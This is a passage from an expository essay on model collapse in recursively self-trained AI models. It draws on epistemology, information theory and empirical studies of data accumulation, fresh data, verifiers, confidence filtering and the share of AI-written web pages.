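Stewart Cohen raised the problem independently in 2002. Cohen (2010), in *Bootstrapping, Defeasible Reasoning, and A Priori Justification*, applies it to the senses. In his example, you test your colour vision by looking at a series of cards. The first looks red, so you conclude that it is red and that your vision worked. After enough cards, you conclude that your vision is reliable. Cohen admits that the test gives weak evidence that your vision is sound, since colours that seemed unstable would have been a sign of trouble and you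 saw none. But if red things always looked green to you, the test would probably reveal nothing wrong.

A model's output can be evidence of its own errors. If it gives two incompatible answers to the same question, at least one is wrong, and a developer can know this without an answer key. Consistent answers are much weaker evidence that the model is right, because it may be making the same error each time.

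It is hard to say which step of the reasoning is faulty. Vogel proposes that you can't use a method to justify believing that the same method is reliable. Cohen objects that this rule also blocks the step from "the card looks red" to "the card is red", because the belief that the card is red supports the conclusion that your eyes are reliable. You would then need evidence that your eyes work before you could trust them at all.

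Weisberg (2010), in *Bootstrapping in General*, regards bootstrapping as an abuse of induction, similar to generalising from a small or biased sample. As Cohen explains Weisberg's rule, evidence supports a conclusion reached through an intermediate step only if it would also support that conclusion directly. A card's looking red is not by itself evidence that your vision works, so neither is a series of such cards. Cohen replies that the rule lets you know that a card looks red and is red, but forbids you to conclude that its apparent colour matches its real one. Douven and Kelp (2013), in *Proper Bootstrapping*, object that Weisberg goes too far in rejecting all bootstrapping, and argue for more modest restrictions.

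In one of Weisberg's examples, Starla already knows that the *Times* is reliable. She reads the first sentence in today's paper, believes it, and becomes very slightly more confident that the next sentence will be true. Cohen agrees with Weisberg that even this small increase is unjustified. To explain why, Cohen names the first sentence "Bill" without opening the paper. Anyone who knows that the *Times* is reliable can already infer that Bill is true. By opening the paper, they learn what Bill is about but get no new evidence that it is true, so they have no more reason to trust the next sentence than before.

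This suggests that if a model has answered 90 percent of questions correctly on independent tests, its answer to a new question is evidence about that question, just as a report in a reliable newspaper is evidence about an event. But the answer is not further evidence that the model is reliable, and it gives the model no information that its own parameters did not already determine.

### Beliefs that support one another

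A large body of model output can seem trustworthy because its parts fit together. Some philosophers think that beliefs are justified by fitting together, a view called coherentism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* distinguishes this view from the theory that coherence makes beliefs true.

The isolation objection is that coherence relates beliefs only to other beliefs, so a set of beliefs could be perfectly coherent and have no contact with the world. The statements in a well-plotted detective novel support one another, but the events never happened. The Stanford Encyclopedia also describes the related "alternative systems" objection, that for every coherent system there could be another that is just as coherent but contradicts it. The author could rewrite the novel so that the cook is guilty instead of the butler. If coherence were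 enough for justification, a reader would be equally justified in believing either version.

Most influential coherentists have replied by giving a special role to beliefs that are close to experience. In *The Structure of Empirical Knowledge* (1985), Laurence BonJour called them "cognitively spontaneous beliefs", which occur to a person without inference or choice, as when you look up and find yourself believing there is a red book on the desk. BonJour held that a system of beliefs is justified only if it keeps taking in such beliefs and treats many of them as reliable. He argued that if the system stays coherent for a long time, even though new beliefs could contradict it at any time, the best explanation is that it roughly matches the world.

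The reply works only if the spontaneous beliefs come from outside the system they are supposed to test. A language model's samples come from the model's own probabilities and a random number generator, although they are spontaneous in the sense that nobody chooses them word by word and they can be surprising. If successive models train on such samples and their statements remain coherent, we can explain the coherence without supposing that the statements match the world, since the samples were never likely to contradict the model that produced them.

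BonJour later gave up coherentism, and even the 1985 account did not treat coherence as sufficient for justification. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentism in Epistemology*, BonJour also imposed an internalist condition, roughly that the believer must have access to the reasons for the belief.

### What processing cannot add

Information theory offers an exact version of Wittgenstein's point. The mutual information $I(X;Y)$ measures, in bits, how much knowing $Y$ reduces uncertainty about $X$. If $Z$ depends on $X$ only through $Y$, the data-processing inequality states that

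$$I(X;Z) \le I(X;Y).$$

Suppose the mill delivers the old flour and the new flour equally often, so the type in today's sack, $X$, carries one bit of information. A baker inspects the sack and writes a note of the type, $Y$, which is right 90 percent of the time and so carries 0.53 bits about the flour. An apprentice who has not seen the sack copies the note, also with a 10 percent chance of error. The copy, $Z$, is right 82 percent of the time and carries 0.32 bits. A perfect copy would carry 0.53 bits, and the apprentice could not get more than that from the note by any method.

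Li and colleagues give a short proof. The information that $Y$ and $Z$ jointly provide about $X$ can be added up in either order:

$$I(X;Y) + I(X;Z \mid Y) = I(X;Z) + I(X;Y \mid Z).$$

The apprentice's copy adds no information about the flour once you have the note, so the second term on the left is zero. The last term on the right cannot be negative, so the inequality follows.

If each model in a loop learns only from its predecessor's output, then by the same argument no model can contain more information about the task than its predecessor did. Random sampling adds no such information, because the random numbers are unrelated to the task.

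Li and colleagues call collapse the "predicted outcome" of such a loop, but they acknowledge that the inequality alone would also allow a series of perfect copies.

With an outside signal, the limit is higher. If $Z_t$ is the current model and $S$ is the signal, then

$$I(X;Z_{t+1}) \le I(X;Z_t) + I(X;S \mid Z_t).$$

The extra term is the information about the task that the signal adds to what the model already contains. In the bakery example, a photocopy of the first baker's note would add nothing, but a second baker who inspects the sack separately and is also right 90 percent of the time would raise the total from 0.53 to 0.74 bits.

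Mutual information is different from accuracy. Yes-or-no notes that are wrong 90 percent of the time carry as much information as notes that are right 90 percent of the time, because anyone who knew about the reversal could reverse each one. A limit on information therefore does not always limit how well a model scores.

### Making information usable

Self-generated data may still help, even when it adds no new information. The number 8,633 determines its prime factors, 89 and 97, so in information theory, someone who has the number gains no information from seeing the factors. But a program that tries the primes in order needs 24 divisions to find them.

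Zenil and colleagues use "accessible information" to mean the part of the available information that a procedure can use with limited computing resources. The data-processing inequality limits the total, but computation can increase the accessible part. Training a model on its own majority answers does this. Before training, a single attempt may give the model's most common answer only 60 percent of the time, so identifying that answer takes many attempts. After training, one attempt is enough to get it.

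A model could write its own training examples for factoring. It would pick two primes, multiply them, and record the product as the question and the primes as the answer. The examples would be correct as long as the multiplication was, and training on them could make the model better at factoring numbers of that size without adding any new facts about the world.

Han, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Cognitive Mapping of Learning by Thinking Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, discuss Self-Instruct, a method that expanded 175 starting tasks into about 52,000 model-written instructions for fine-tuning. It raised the model's score on Super-NaturalInstructions, an instruction-following test, by 33 percentage points. The starting tasks contributed some outside information, but 175 seem too few to have taught the model most of the abilities it needed. More likely, it already had many of these abilities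 and learned to use them when asked.

People also learn without new observations. Han and colleagues cite a 1989 study in which students who explained more of a worked example to themselves later solved more problems. Stronger students may explain more, so the comparison does not prove that explaining caused the improvement. Han and colleagues also cite Einstein's thought experiment about chasing a beam of light. In their view, such thinking is reliable partly because it is continually checked against perception and by other people.

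The strong claim is therefore true only for facts that do not follow from what the model already contains. Nobody can tell whether the baker's note was wrong just by thinking about it, or work out where people live now from their old addresses.

### Why checking can be easier than producing

A program had to try 24 primes to factor 8,633, but checking the answer takes one multiplication. Many other problems are easier to check than to solve. A Sudoku may take half an hour to solve, but anyone can check a finished grid in a minute. *Beyond Model Collapse* (2025) assumes that people and machines find it easier to tell good examples from bad than to generate good ones, and studies how such judgements can prevent collapse.

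Suppose 20 percent of a model's answers are right, and a checker accepts 90 percent of the right answers and 10 percent of the wrong ones. Of every 100 answers, the checker accepts 18 right ones and 8 wrong ones, so 69 percent of the accepted answers are right. In general,

$$\text{odds after checking} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{accept} \mid \text{right})}{P(\text{accept} \mid \text{wrong})}.$$

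If the checker accepts right and wrong answers equally often, the fraction equals 1 and the check provides no evidence about which answers are right. Roxanne's test of the gauge had this problem, because a broken gauge would pass it as easily as a working one.

A model can check its own answers. One that is bad at guessing a number's factors may still be good at multiplication, so it can catch wrong guesses by multiplying them out. This does not violate the data-processing inequality, because the model could already multiply. Training on the accepted answers transfers some of that ability to the model's guessing.

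How much further checking helps depends on whether the checker repeats its mistakes. In the example, a second check with unrelated mistakes would raise the share of right answers from 69 to 95 percent, but one with exactly the same mistakes would leave it at 69 percent.

For some questions, checking an answer is no easier than producing one. A model needs the same knowledge to judge from memory whether a caraway rye comes from a certain valley as it would use to name the valley. If that knowledge is wrong, the model will probably name the wrong valley and then judge that answer correct.

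### When agreement is evidence

Two witnesses to an event are better than one if they make different mistakes. Suppose each is right 80 percent of the time about a yes/no question. If they answer independently and agree, the probability that they are right is

$$\frac{0.8^2}{0.8^2 + 0.2^2} \approx 0.94.$$

If the second witness just repeats what the first one said, the probability stays at 0.80. If the second witness repeats the first half the time and answers independently the other half, their agreement raises it to 0.86.

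Samples from a language model are only partly independent, because each is drawn with fresh random numbers but all reflect the same model, with the same misconceptions. Suppose a model has the right idea about 80 percent of yes/no questions and the wrong idea about the rest, and each answer has a 5 percent chance of a slip that reverses it. A single answer is then right 77 percent of the time. If two answers agree, the probability that they are right rises to 79.8 percent. If ten agree, it is 80 percent, and further agreement can't raise it.

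The extra samples can reveal slips but not misconceptions, just as extra copies of a newspaper can reveal a smudge in one copy but not the reporter's mistakes. A second model with unrelated misconceptions could raise the figure to about 94 percent. Two models that learned from much the same web pages would probably share some misconceptions, so the gain would be smaller.

Agreement among a single model's samples is most useful when most of the model's errors are slips. A long calculation offers many places to slip, and different slips usually lead to different wrong answers. This may explain the success of self-consistency, a method that takes a majority vote over many lines of reasoning. Han and colleagues report that it improved results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, though the size of the improvement varied between models.

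### Filtering by the model's own confidence

*Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that models can avoid collapse by filtering their own output according to internal confidence scores, without outside validation and even without any real data. This appears to contradict the earlier claims about closed loops. With neither the filter nor enough real data, the error in their analysis grows exponentially, much faster than the steady drift of the mean in the bell-curve example.

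Fu and colleagues bound the error for a finite number of samples, then extend the framework to language models, where they characterise the conditions for stable training. One condition is that confidence must be related to the quality of the output. Otherwise, filtering by confidence is no better than discarding output at random.

The theorem does not contradict the data-processing inequality either. It shows that a closed loop can avoid getting steadily worse, which is possible even though, under the inequality, the loop cannot gain information about the world. For example, a model could retain its accurate information along with its confident mistakes.

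Self-training can also change the confidence scores that such a filter relies on. *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (2026) measured how self-training and several remedies affect a model's confidence. One remedy, the focal loss, is a training objective that gives less weight to examples the model already predicts well. It left a self-trained model underconfident, but adjusting a single number, the temperature, largely corrected this. Changing the temperature keeps the options in the same order but changes the model's confidence in them. With two options, for instance, doubling the temperature lowers a confidence of 90 percent to 75 percent, so a filter that accepts only answers above 80 percent would reject an answer it had previously accepted.

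High confidence is not always a reason to train on a text. *Temperature, Not Knowledge* also describes ForTIFAI, a method that ignores tokens the model predicts with confidence above a threshold. Models trained this way could train on 2.3 times as much synthetic data before collapsing. If confidence means only that the model assigns a text high probability, a strict filter for high confidence would also reject rare but correct text, such as the recipe for caraway rye.

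The evidence is less favourable when a model has to correct its answers as well as judge them. According to Han and colleagues, a 2024 study by Huang and co-authors found that self-correction without outside feedback often fails to improve a model's reasoning and can make it worse. But results vary by task. Han and colleagues also cite an average gain of about 20 percentage points across seven tasks for Self-Refine, in which a model criticises and revises its own work.

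Correction is riskier than filtering because it can turn a right answer into a wrong one. If a model gets 80 percent of its answers right, then on review fixes 30 percent of the wrong ones but spoils 10 percent of the right ones, its accuracy falls to 78 percent. At this starting accuracy, reviewing helps only if the model is more than four times as likely to fix a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. A filter that wrongly rejects a good answer loses only one training example. These findings are therefore compatible with the theorem of Fu and colleagues, which concerns choosing what to train on and does not show that a model can repair its own mistakes.

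### The comparison with echo chambers

People can also end up hearing mainly what they already believe. In *Breaking ChatGPT to fix Echo Chambers?*, an essay for the American Philosophical Association's blog, Basl and Leshem (2024) suggest that model collapse could help philosophers study this problem.

Basl and Leshem start from the philosopher Thi Nguyen's distinction between epistemic bubbles and echo chambers. A person in an epistemic bubble lacks relevant information. Basl and Leshem imagine a Bostonian who has never left New England and believes that Dunkin' Donuts is the world's most popular coffee chain. A quick search would burst the bubble by showing that Starbucks is bigger. In an echo chamber, the person has learned to distrust contrary evidence, and might treat the search result as proof of a plot by Starbucks. More information doesn't help such a person much. Nguyen recommends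 a "social epistemic reboot", in which someone rebuilds their beliefs in a new social setting, as many students do when they leave home for college.

Basl and Leshem compare collapse mainly with echo chambers. They argue that in both cases bad information damages how the person or model handles later information. A learning algorithm treats its training data as the truth, much as a person who is certain of a belief reinterprets everything else to fit it. They suggest that bubbles may be short-lived, because living in one can damage a person's judgement and turn the bubble into something worse. They also hope that experiments on models could indicate how much good information a damaged community needs to recover. They say that the analogy needs refinement and that they are not claiming collapsed models are in echo chambers.

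Ordinary recursive training looks more like a bubble. When the caraway rye disappears from the recipes, the next model lacks information about it but has not learned to discount sources that supply it. If a developer adds human recipes for the rye, training makes the model more likely to produce them, whatever it produced before. In Le's experiments, fresh human text restored rare words and corrected outdated addresses without special effort to overcome resistance. Rare items can vanish through finite sampling alone, although the essay attributes collapse to inappropriate patterns that models learn from data.

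The comparison with echo chambers fits better when a model helps to choose its own training data. A majority-vote reward gives nothing to a correct answer that most of the model's attempts contradict. A filter based on the model's confidence could likewise reject a true human-written sentence because the model assigns it a low probability. Contrary evidence may therefore be available but have no effect, because the model's existing predictions determine whether it is used for training.

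Restarting from an earlier model is the nearest equivalent of Nguyen's reboot, but it erases everything learned since that version, true or false. Le's restarting chains retained far fewer facts about the invented people than the inheriting chains did. A person who moves away to college, by contrast, usually remembers their old home town.

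## What keeps a self-training loop from failing?

A remedy that stops a self-training loop from failing may show what the loop lacked, but a remedy can work even if its absence didn't cause the failure. The inference is safer when researchers change one thing at a time, as some have done by keeping old data, adding fresh data or checking the model's output.

### Keeping the old data

In the simplest version of the bread loop, each new model trains only on its predecessor's output. Researchers call this workflow "replace". In the "accumulate" workflow, the developer adds each new batch to everything that came before. Model 9 trains on the 10,000 human recipes and nine synthetic batches of the same size. Human recipes make up only a tenth of the total, but they still include the five for caraway rye.

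In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared the two workflows in language models with 9 million to 125 million parameters. They trained a model from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and had it write a new collection of the same size. Each later model, also trained from scratch, got either the newest stories alone (replacement) or all the stories so far (accumulation). Loss on held-out original stories rose over the generations under replacement, whereas it stayed level or fell under accumulation. One eighth-generation model trained under replacement wrote about "Grandma's possibilitant".

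An accumulating training set also gets bigger, which might explain the difference by itself. The researchers therefore ran a version with only synthetic stories in which the training set grew just as fast. The models still got worse, though more slowly, so size alone doesn't explain the benefit of keeping the old data. The old data doesn't have to be written by humans. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote TinyStories, so the "real" data in this experiment was synthetic too, but it came from outside the loop.

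Accumulation worked less well for images. In variational autoencoders trained on photographs of faces, the error still rose, though much more slowly than with replacement. The generated faces still varied in major features such as gender, but lost details such as glasses.

A short calculation shows why keeping data helps so much. Each new batch of $n$ baking times misses the current model's mean by a random amount with variance $\sigma^2/n$, and with replacement these misses simply add up, as in the bell-curve example. With accumulation, the $i$-th batch is only one of $i$ batches, so its miss moves the overall average by $1/i$ as much and adds $1/i^2$ as much to the expected squared error. After $k$ batches the error is

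$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left(1 + \frac14 + \frac19 + \dots + \frac1{k^2}\right) < \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\cdot\frac{\pi^2}{6} \approx 1.64\,\frac{\sigma^2}{n}.$$

Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved the same bound for linear regression. The table gives the error as a multiple of the first model's. In the middle column, the developer discards the old data but draws a larger synthetic batch each time to match the size of the accumulated set.

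| Models trained | Replace | Replace, with growing batches | Accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |
| Limit | none | none | 1.64 |

In *Collapse or Thrive?* (2024), Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the comparison in three settings that other researchers had cited as evidence of danger: bell curves, kernel density estimation and the fine-tuning of language models. For bell curves with 100 samples per generation, they proved that accumulating data limits the mean's expected squared error to about $0.016\sigma^2$, where $\sigma^2$ is the original variance, and that the expected variance falls by less than 2 percent. They also fine-tuned Google's Gemma 2 models, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, on about 12,500 instruction-following examples. Over ten generations, the loss rose when new data replaced the old but not when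 the data accumulated.

Kernel density estimation is a partial exception, because accumulation dilutes an error that every generation repeats but doesn't eliminate it. Borji's fixed-width kernel added 7.5 to the variance in thirty rounds. With accumulation it would have added only about 0.76, but the total would have kept rising slowly. Kazdan and colleagues also found that the loss can grow without limit, though very slowly, unless the developer chooses the kernel's width carefully.

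Few developers can keep training on all their data indefinitely. Kazdan and colleagues tested "accumulate-subsample", in which the developer keeps all the data but trains each model on a random sample of fixed size. In all five settings, the loss ended up between those of the other two workflows, and it usually levelled off. For the mean baking time, the extra random draw raises the limit from 1.64 to about 3 times the first model's error. By generation 99, only about 100 of the 10,000 recipes in a training set are human. A sample may well miss the caraway rye, but the rye stays in the collection, so a later sample can include it.

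### How a small share of synthetic data can do lasting harm

*Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) seems to contradict these results. It proves that enlarging the training set can stop improving the model even if only 1 percent of the data is synthetic.

Suppose human recipes use 10 grams of salt per loaf on average, while an old model's recipes use 12. A developer estimates the human average from a collection in which 10 percent of the recipes come from the old model. With a few dozen recipes, most of the error comes from chance. Adding more recipes in the same proportions reduces that error, but the estimate approaches 10.2 grams instead of 10.

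Dohmatob and colleagues studied linear regression, in which a model learns how much weight to give each of $d$ input variables. With $n$ examples, of which a share $p$ is synthetic, the error is approximately

$$\frac{\sigma^2 d}{n} + p^2 c^2.$$

Here $\sigma^2$ measures the noise in the data, and $c^2$ is the squared gap between the rule behind the synthetic labels and the true rule. As $n$ grows, the first term goes to zero but the second stays the same.

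The warning about 1 percent synthetic data is correct, but the error floor is low. With $p = 0.01$, the floor is $c^2/10{,}000$, one ten-thousandth of the error a model would have after training on unlimited synthetic data. With half the data synthetic, the floor is a quarter of that error.

The papers make different assumptions about how good the synthetic data is. In the accumulating loop, the first generator learned from the original data, so a developer who starts with more of that data also gets a better generator and a smaller $c^2$. Dohmatob and colleagues instead hold $c^2$ fixed while $n$ grows, which fits a developer who collects far more text than before, some of it from an older and weaker model.

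The two groups also define collapse differently. After 100 generations, a developer who accumulates data has 100 times as much as at the start. If all of it were real, the error would be about a hundredth of the first model's. Instead, it is 1.63 times the first model's. By Gerstgrasser and colleagues' definition, this loop has avoided collapse because the error has stopped growing, while by Dohmatob and colleagues' definition it has collapsed because the extra data has brought no improvement.

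Experiments with neural networks partly support the theory. On handwritten digits, networks trained on mixed data stopped improving as the training set grew. With GPT-2 models and short stories, synthetic data only slowed improvement. Dohmatob and colleagues expect a plateau with more data, but the language experiment did not show one.

Kazdan and colleagues found something similar when they fine-tuned the smallest Gemma 2 model on different mixtures. With 1,024 real examples or fewer, adding about 1,000 synthetic ones lowered the loss slightly. With more real examples, adding synthetic ones nearly always raised it, and some training sets of only real data beat mixed sets with ten times as much real data. Based on the regression formula, this may be because chance causes most of the error when real data is scarce, so extra examples help even if they are slightly biased. Once real data is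 plentiful, that bias matters more. These results come from a paper that argues model collapse is unlikely in practice.

### When keeping the old data is not enough

How far does the protection from accumulation extend? Barzilai and Shamir (2025), in *When Models Don't Collapse*, studied models that developers fit by maximum likelihood, choosing the parameters that make the data collected so far most probable. They proved that such models stay close to the truth even as the share of real data approaches zero, provided that several conditions hold:

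- The model can represent the true distribution exactly.
- Every setting of the parameters allows the same set of outcomes, and different settings give different distributions.
- Near the true parameters, the model's probabilities change smoothly, without sudden jumps.
- The data carries some information about every parameter.
- The number of samples per generation is large enough, though it needs to grow only like a power of the logarithm of the number of generations.

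Without smoothness, accumulation can fail almost immediately. In one of Barzilai and Shamir's counterexamples, true baking times are spread evenly between zero and one hour, but the model can also place a little probability between two and three hours, partly in an extremely narrow spike. Model 1 is almost perfect, but it gives these long times a total probability of about $1/(4n)$. When the developer draws $n$ new times from it, the chance that at least one falls between two and three hours is roughly one in five.

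If that happens, a spike centred on the stray time makes that time enormously probable, which outweighs the slightly worse fit everywhere else. Maximum likelihood therefore moves a substantial share of the probability to the spike. Model 2 is badly wrong, even though its training set still contains all the original data. Barzilai and Shamir can construct a family of models that fails this way for any sample size, and the chance of failure doesn't shrink as the sample grows.

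They acknowledge that the construction is artificial, but they expect ordinary neural networks to meet most of the conditions at least approximately. The hardest condition to meet seems to be that the model can represent the truth exactly. Failure to meet it may be why the error kept rising for the face generators, although Gerstgrasser and colleagues leave the cause open.

Accumulation can also come too late, after relevant variables have been discarded. Statisticians who have thousands of variables often rank them by how closely they relate to the outcome and discard most of them before fitting a model. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) examines what happens when a previous model supplies the outcomes. The ranking then reflects what that model learned, and no later fit can use a relevant variable once the screening discards it. In data on 4,088 gene-expression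 variables from only 71 observations, repeated synthetic labelling moved the selection away from the variables that would have been chosen using real labels. Models fitted to the selected variables then predicted less well, even when Zhang and Chen gave them real labels again.

More data makes a ranking of variables more precise, but it can't by itself correct a wrong one. Zhang and Chen conclude that accumulating data works here only if the relevant variables still rank above the others in the combined data. Keeping a fixed share of real labels helps preserve the right ranking, but it doesn't make the ranking more precise if the sample size is fixed.

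### How much fresh data is enough?

Accumulating data keeps errors from building up, but it does not remove existing errors. If each model fits the accumulated data exactly, its output only repeats the mix of data the developer already has. The retained text also includes addresses and prices that have since changed. Correcting these errors requires new data.

Zenil and colleagues calculated how much. Let $P$ be the distribution of the real data and $Q_t$ the model's distribution in generation $t$. A share $\alpha_t$ of the next training set is fresh and the rest comes from the model. If the next model fits this mixture exactly, then

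$$Q_{t+1} = \alpha_t P + (1-\alpha_t)\,Q_t.$$

Subtracting $P$ from both sides gives

$$Q_{t+1} - P = (1-\alpha_t)(Q_t - P),$$

so each round leaves a fraction $1-\alpha_t$ of the error. With 10 percent fresh data in every generation, 90 percent of the original error remains after one round, 35 percent after ten and almost nothing after a hundred.

The fresh share doesn't have to stay at any fixed level. Suppose it shrinks as $\alpha_t = 1/(t+2)$, so that it is one half at first, then a third, then a quarter. The fraction of the original error that remains after $t$ rounds is

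$$\frac12 \cdot \frac23 \cdot \frac34 \cdots \frac{t}{t+1} = \frac{1}{t+1}.$$

Each numerator cancels the denominator before it, so 1 percent of the error is left after 99 rounds. In the long run the error approaches zero, even though the share of fresh data does too.

Now let the share shrink faster, as $\alpha_t = 1/(t+2)^2$, starting with a quarter, a ninth and a sixteenth. The remaining fraction is

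$$\left(1-\frac14\right)\left(1-\frac19\right)\cdots\left(1-\frac{1}{(t+1)^2}\right) = \frac{t+2}{2(t+1)},$$

which approaches one half. However long the loop runs, half of the original error stays. The outcome depends on the sum of the shares. One half plus a third plus a quarter and so on grows without limit, while a quarter plus a ninth plus a sixteenth and so on never exceeds 0.65.

*How Recursive Training Collapses and What Can Be Done About It* appears to reach the opposite conclusion. It proves that gradually reducing the share of real data always fails eventually, and that for normal distributions, a constant share always works better than a decreasing one if the total amount of real data is the same.

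The mixture calculation, however, assumes that every model fits its training distribution perfectly, so the only error to remove is the original one. With a finite number of samples, every generation adds new error. Let $e_t$ be the expected squared error of the mean baking time and $N_t$ the number of samples. If the spread of the times stays at $\sigma$, then

$$e_{t+1} = (1-\alpha_t)^2\,e_t + \frac{\sigma^2}{N_t}.$$

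If $N_t$ stays fixed while $\alpha_t$ shrinks, the correction gets weaker but the new error does not. The table shows the result after 100 generations, starting from a model with no error.

| Samples per generation | Fresh share | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | None | $1.00\,\sigma^2$ |
| 100 | $1/(t+2)$ | $0.34\,\sigma^2$ |
| 100 | Constant 4.2% | $0.12\,\sigma^2$ |
| $(t+2)^2$ | $1/(t+2)$ | $0.01\,\sigma^2$ |

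With 100 samples per generation, the constant and decreasing schedules both use about 420 fresh examples in total, and the constant one does better, as the workshop paper claims. With the decreasing schedule, the error keeps growing, about a third as fast as it would with no fresh data. By generation 98, the developer adds only one fresh example per round.

Growing the sample size reverses the outcome because the number of fresh examples rises even as their share falls. Zenil and colleagues' result for finite samples requires this number, $N_t\alpha_t$, to grow without limit. In the table, the growing schedule needs more than 5,000 fresh examples, so its accuracy depends on having much more real data. The two papers are therefore compatible if the workshop paper's proof keeps the number of samples per generation fixed, as the usual bell-curve loop does.

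Fresh data also can't stop a training procedure from repeating a mistake. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) examines diffusion models that receive fresh real samples in every round. It identifies four sources of error and shows that one of them, truncation, alone is enough to make the models drift from the real data.

### Checking the output

Old and fresh data both correct a model by giving it better examples. A verifier can correct it just by removing some of the examples the model generated.

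In *Beyond Model Collapse*, Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues worked out for simple classifiers when such selection succeeds, and they also tested it on news summaries by the language model Llama 2. They found that even a weak verifier can, under the right conditions, select data good enough to train a model that outperforms the one that wrote the data. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* studies repeated rounds and finds that an external verifier, either a person or a better model, prevents collapse by bringing in information. (Fu and colleagues' theorem about filtering by a model's own confidence shows that stability, unlike new information, does not always require an outside judge.)

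The mistakes a verifier misses limit how far the loop can improve. Adding a second check doesn't help if it misses the same ones. If the next model imitates the accepted answers exactly, the verifier will miss all its mistakes, so more rounds with the same verifier won't improve it.

Checking for correctness does not protect rare items either. A baker who tries every recipe throws out the inedible loaves but accepts both white bread and caraway rye. The rye can still vanish by chance, as it did without the baker, leaving recipes that all work but make fewer kinds of bread.

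The board game Go shows how much a self-training loop can achieve with a reliable verifier. In self-play, a program plays both sides of a huge number of games and learns from the results, with the fixed rules of the game determining who won. KataGo, an open-source program trained mainly this way, plays better than the best human professionals.

KataGo has nevertheless lost to opponents that play badly. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained programs solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. These programs won more than 97 percent of their games against KataGo at superhuman settings. Their best-known method is to let KataGo encircle a group of stones and then surround the encircling ring. KataGo doesn't respond to the danger until it is too late to save the ring. Human experts have learned this method and beaten KataGo without a computer's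 help.

The rules gave the correct result in every one of these games, a loss for KataGo, but they can only give results for games that are played. In self-play, KataGo's opponent had the same blind spot, so it presumably rarely set this trap or punished a player who fell into it. The special opponents added unfamiliar positions, while the method of deciding who had won stayed the same. A few such positions may not be enough, because Wang, Gleave and colleagues found that the weakness persisted in versions of KataGo trained to resist the attack. Similarly, a proof checker can reject every invalid proof, but it can't reveal which kinds of theorems a model never attempts.

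### Filters that make things worse

Developers often filter synthetic text by how typical it looks, which is easier than checking whether it is correct. Le tested several such filters on the trigram models trained on Darwin, with no fresh text. The table shows rare-word coverage and perplexity on human text in generation 12, both relative to generation 0.

| What the filter kept | Rare-word coverage | Growth in perplexity |
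|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.20 | 7.7 |
| A random half | 0.20 | 7.7 |
| Text the model itself found likely | 0.24 | 7.9 |
| Text a reference model found likely | 0.02 | 11.2 |
| Text whose word sequences matched human text | 0.03 | 107.5 |
| Text with more rare words | 0.56 | 12.3 |

Filtering by the trigram model's own probabilities had no more effect than discarding half the text at random. Le's explanation is that these probabilities don't distinguish very sharply between lines. A neural network's probabilities do, and filtering by them was destructive. In chains of OPT-125m models, keeping the text to which the model assigned the highest probability reduced coverage to 0.05, compared with 0.57 for a random half. The output also became less varied, falling from 940 distinct three-word sequences per thousand words to 267. In the small character-level transformer, this filter also raised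 the error on human text from 3.93 to 5.18 bits per character.

Rare words make a passage less probable, so a filter that keeps probable text removes them faster than chance alone would. Le compares this to conformist learning in human cultures, in which people prefer to copy what most others do and uncommon practices die out sooner.

The filter that matched word sequences used human text from outside the loop, but this did not prevent the damage. It removed nearly all the rare words and increased perplexity far more than using no filter did. The filter favored passages that resembled human text, and a model can produce such passages by repeating common phrases. By contrast, the quality filter that helped in Guo and colleagues' experiment tested whether a passage made sense.

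When Le reversed the filter to favour rare words, more of them survived, but perplexity grew faster than with no filter. The model's mistakes are often rare too, so the filter also kept many of those. A developer who looks only at frequency can't distinguish a rare but valid recipe, such as one for caraway rye, from a mistaken one that calls for a cup of salt.

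## Have these effects appeared in models in use?

In a controlled chain, researchers know which text came from which model. Nobody has such records for the web, and many developers don't disclose exactly what their models trained on, so the evidence about models in use is mostly indirect. Researchers have estimated how much web text comes from models, and in a few cases they have traced a particular error. The models' progress is also evidence.

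### How much of the web do models write?

In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a study for the Pew Research Center, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) sampled English-language pages from Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive that takes a snapshot of the public web about once a month. They ran 10,000 random pages from each of 49 snapshots through Open Pangram, a program that estimates from the wording how much of a text is AI-written. In the July 2026 snapshot, 10 percent of pages showed significant signs of AI authorship or editing.

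A snapshot mixes old pages with new ones. The share was 35 percent among pages dated after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Only 10 to 15 percent of pages carry a date, and they aren't a random subset, but the Pew Research Center notes that another team found the same share among newly published websites in a different archive.

The detector estimates the overall share of AI-written pages more reliably than it classifies single pages. It flagged about 1 percent of pages from 2021, and most of those flags were probably false alarms. It agreed with a commercial version of the same detector on 96 percent of a test set of 62,370 pages, but most pages are clearly human-written and easy to agree on. The published figures imply that the two versions agreed on slightly less than half of the pages that either one flagged. The overall percentages they flagged were still reasonably close.

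Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, arrived at a much higher figure, 24 percent of pages in August 2026. They analysed 5.1 million Common Crawl pages in all languages and corrected for the detectors' mistakes. If $p$ is the true share of AI pages, $s$ the fraction of them that a detector catches, and $f$ the fraction of human pages that it wrongly flags, then

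$$\text{flagged share} = s\,p + f\,(1-p).$$

Suppose a detector catches half of AI pages and wrongly flags 1 percent of human ones. If it flags 10 percent of all pages, the true share of AI pages is about 18 percent. Visokay and colleagues estimated error rates like these from texts of known origin and from pages that predate ChatGPT.

The two studies agree on which kinds of site have the most AI text, but not on how much there is.

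| Domain | Bestvater and colleagues, English pages, 2026 | Visokay and colleagues, all languages, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| .com | 9.4% | 29.5% |
| .org | 4.6% | 14.6% |
| .edu | 1.0% | 6.1% |
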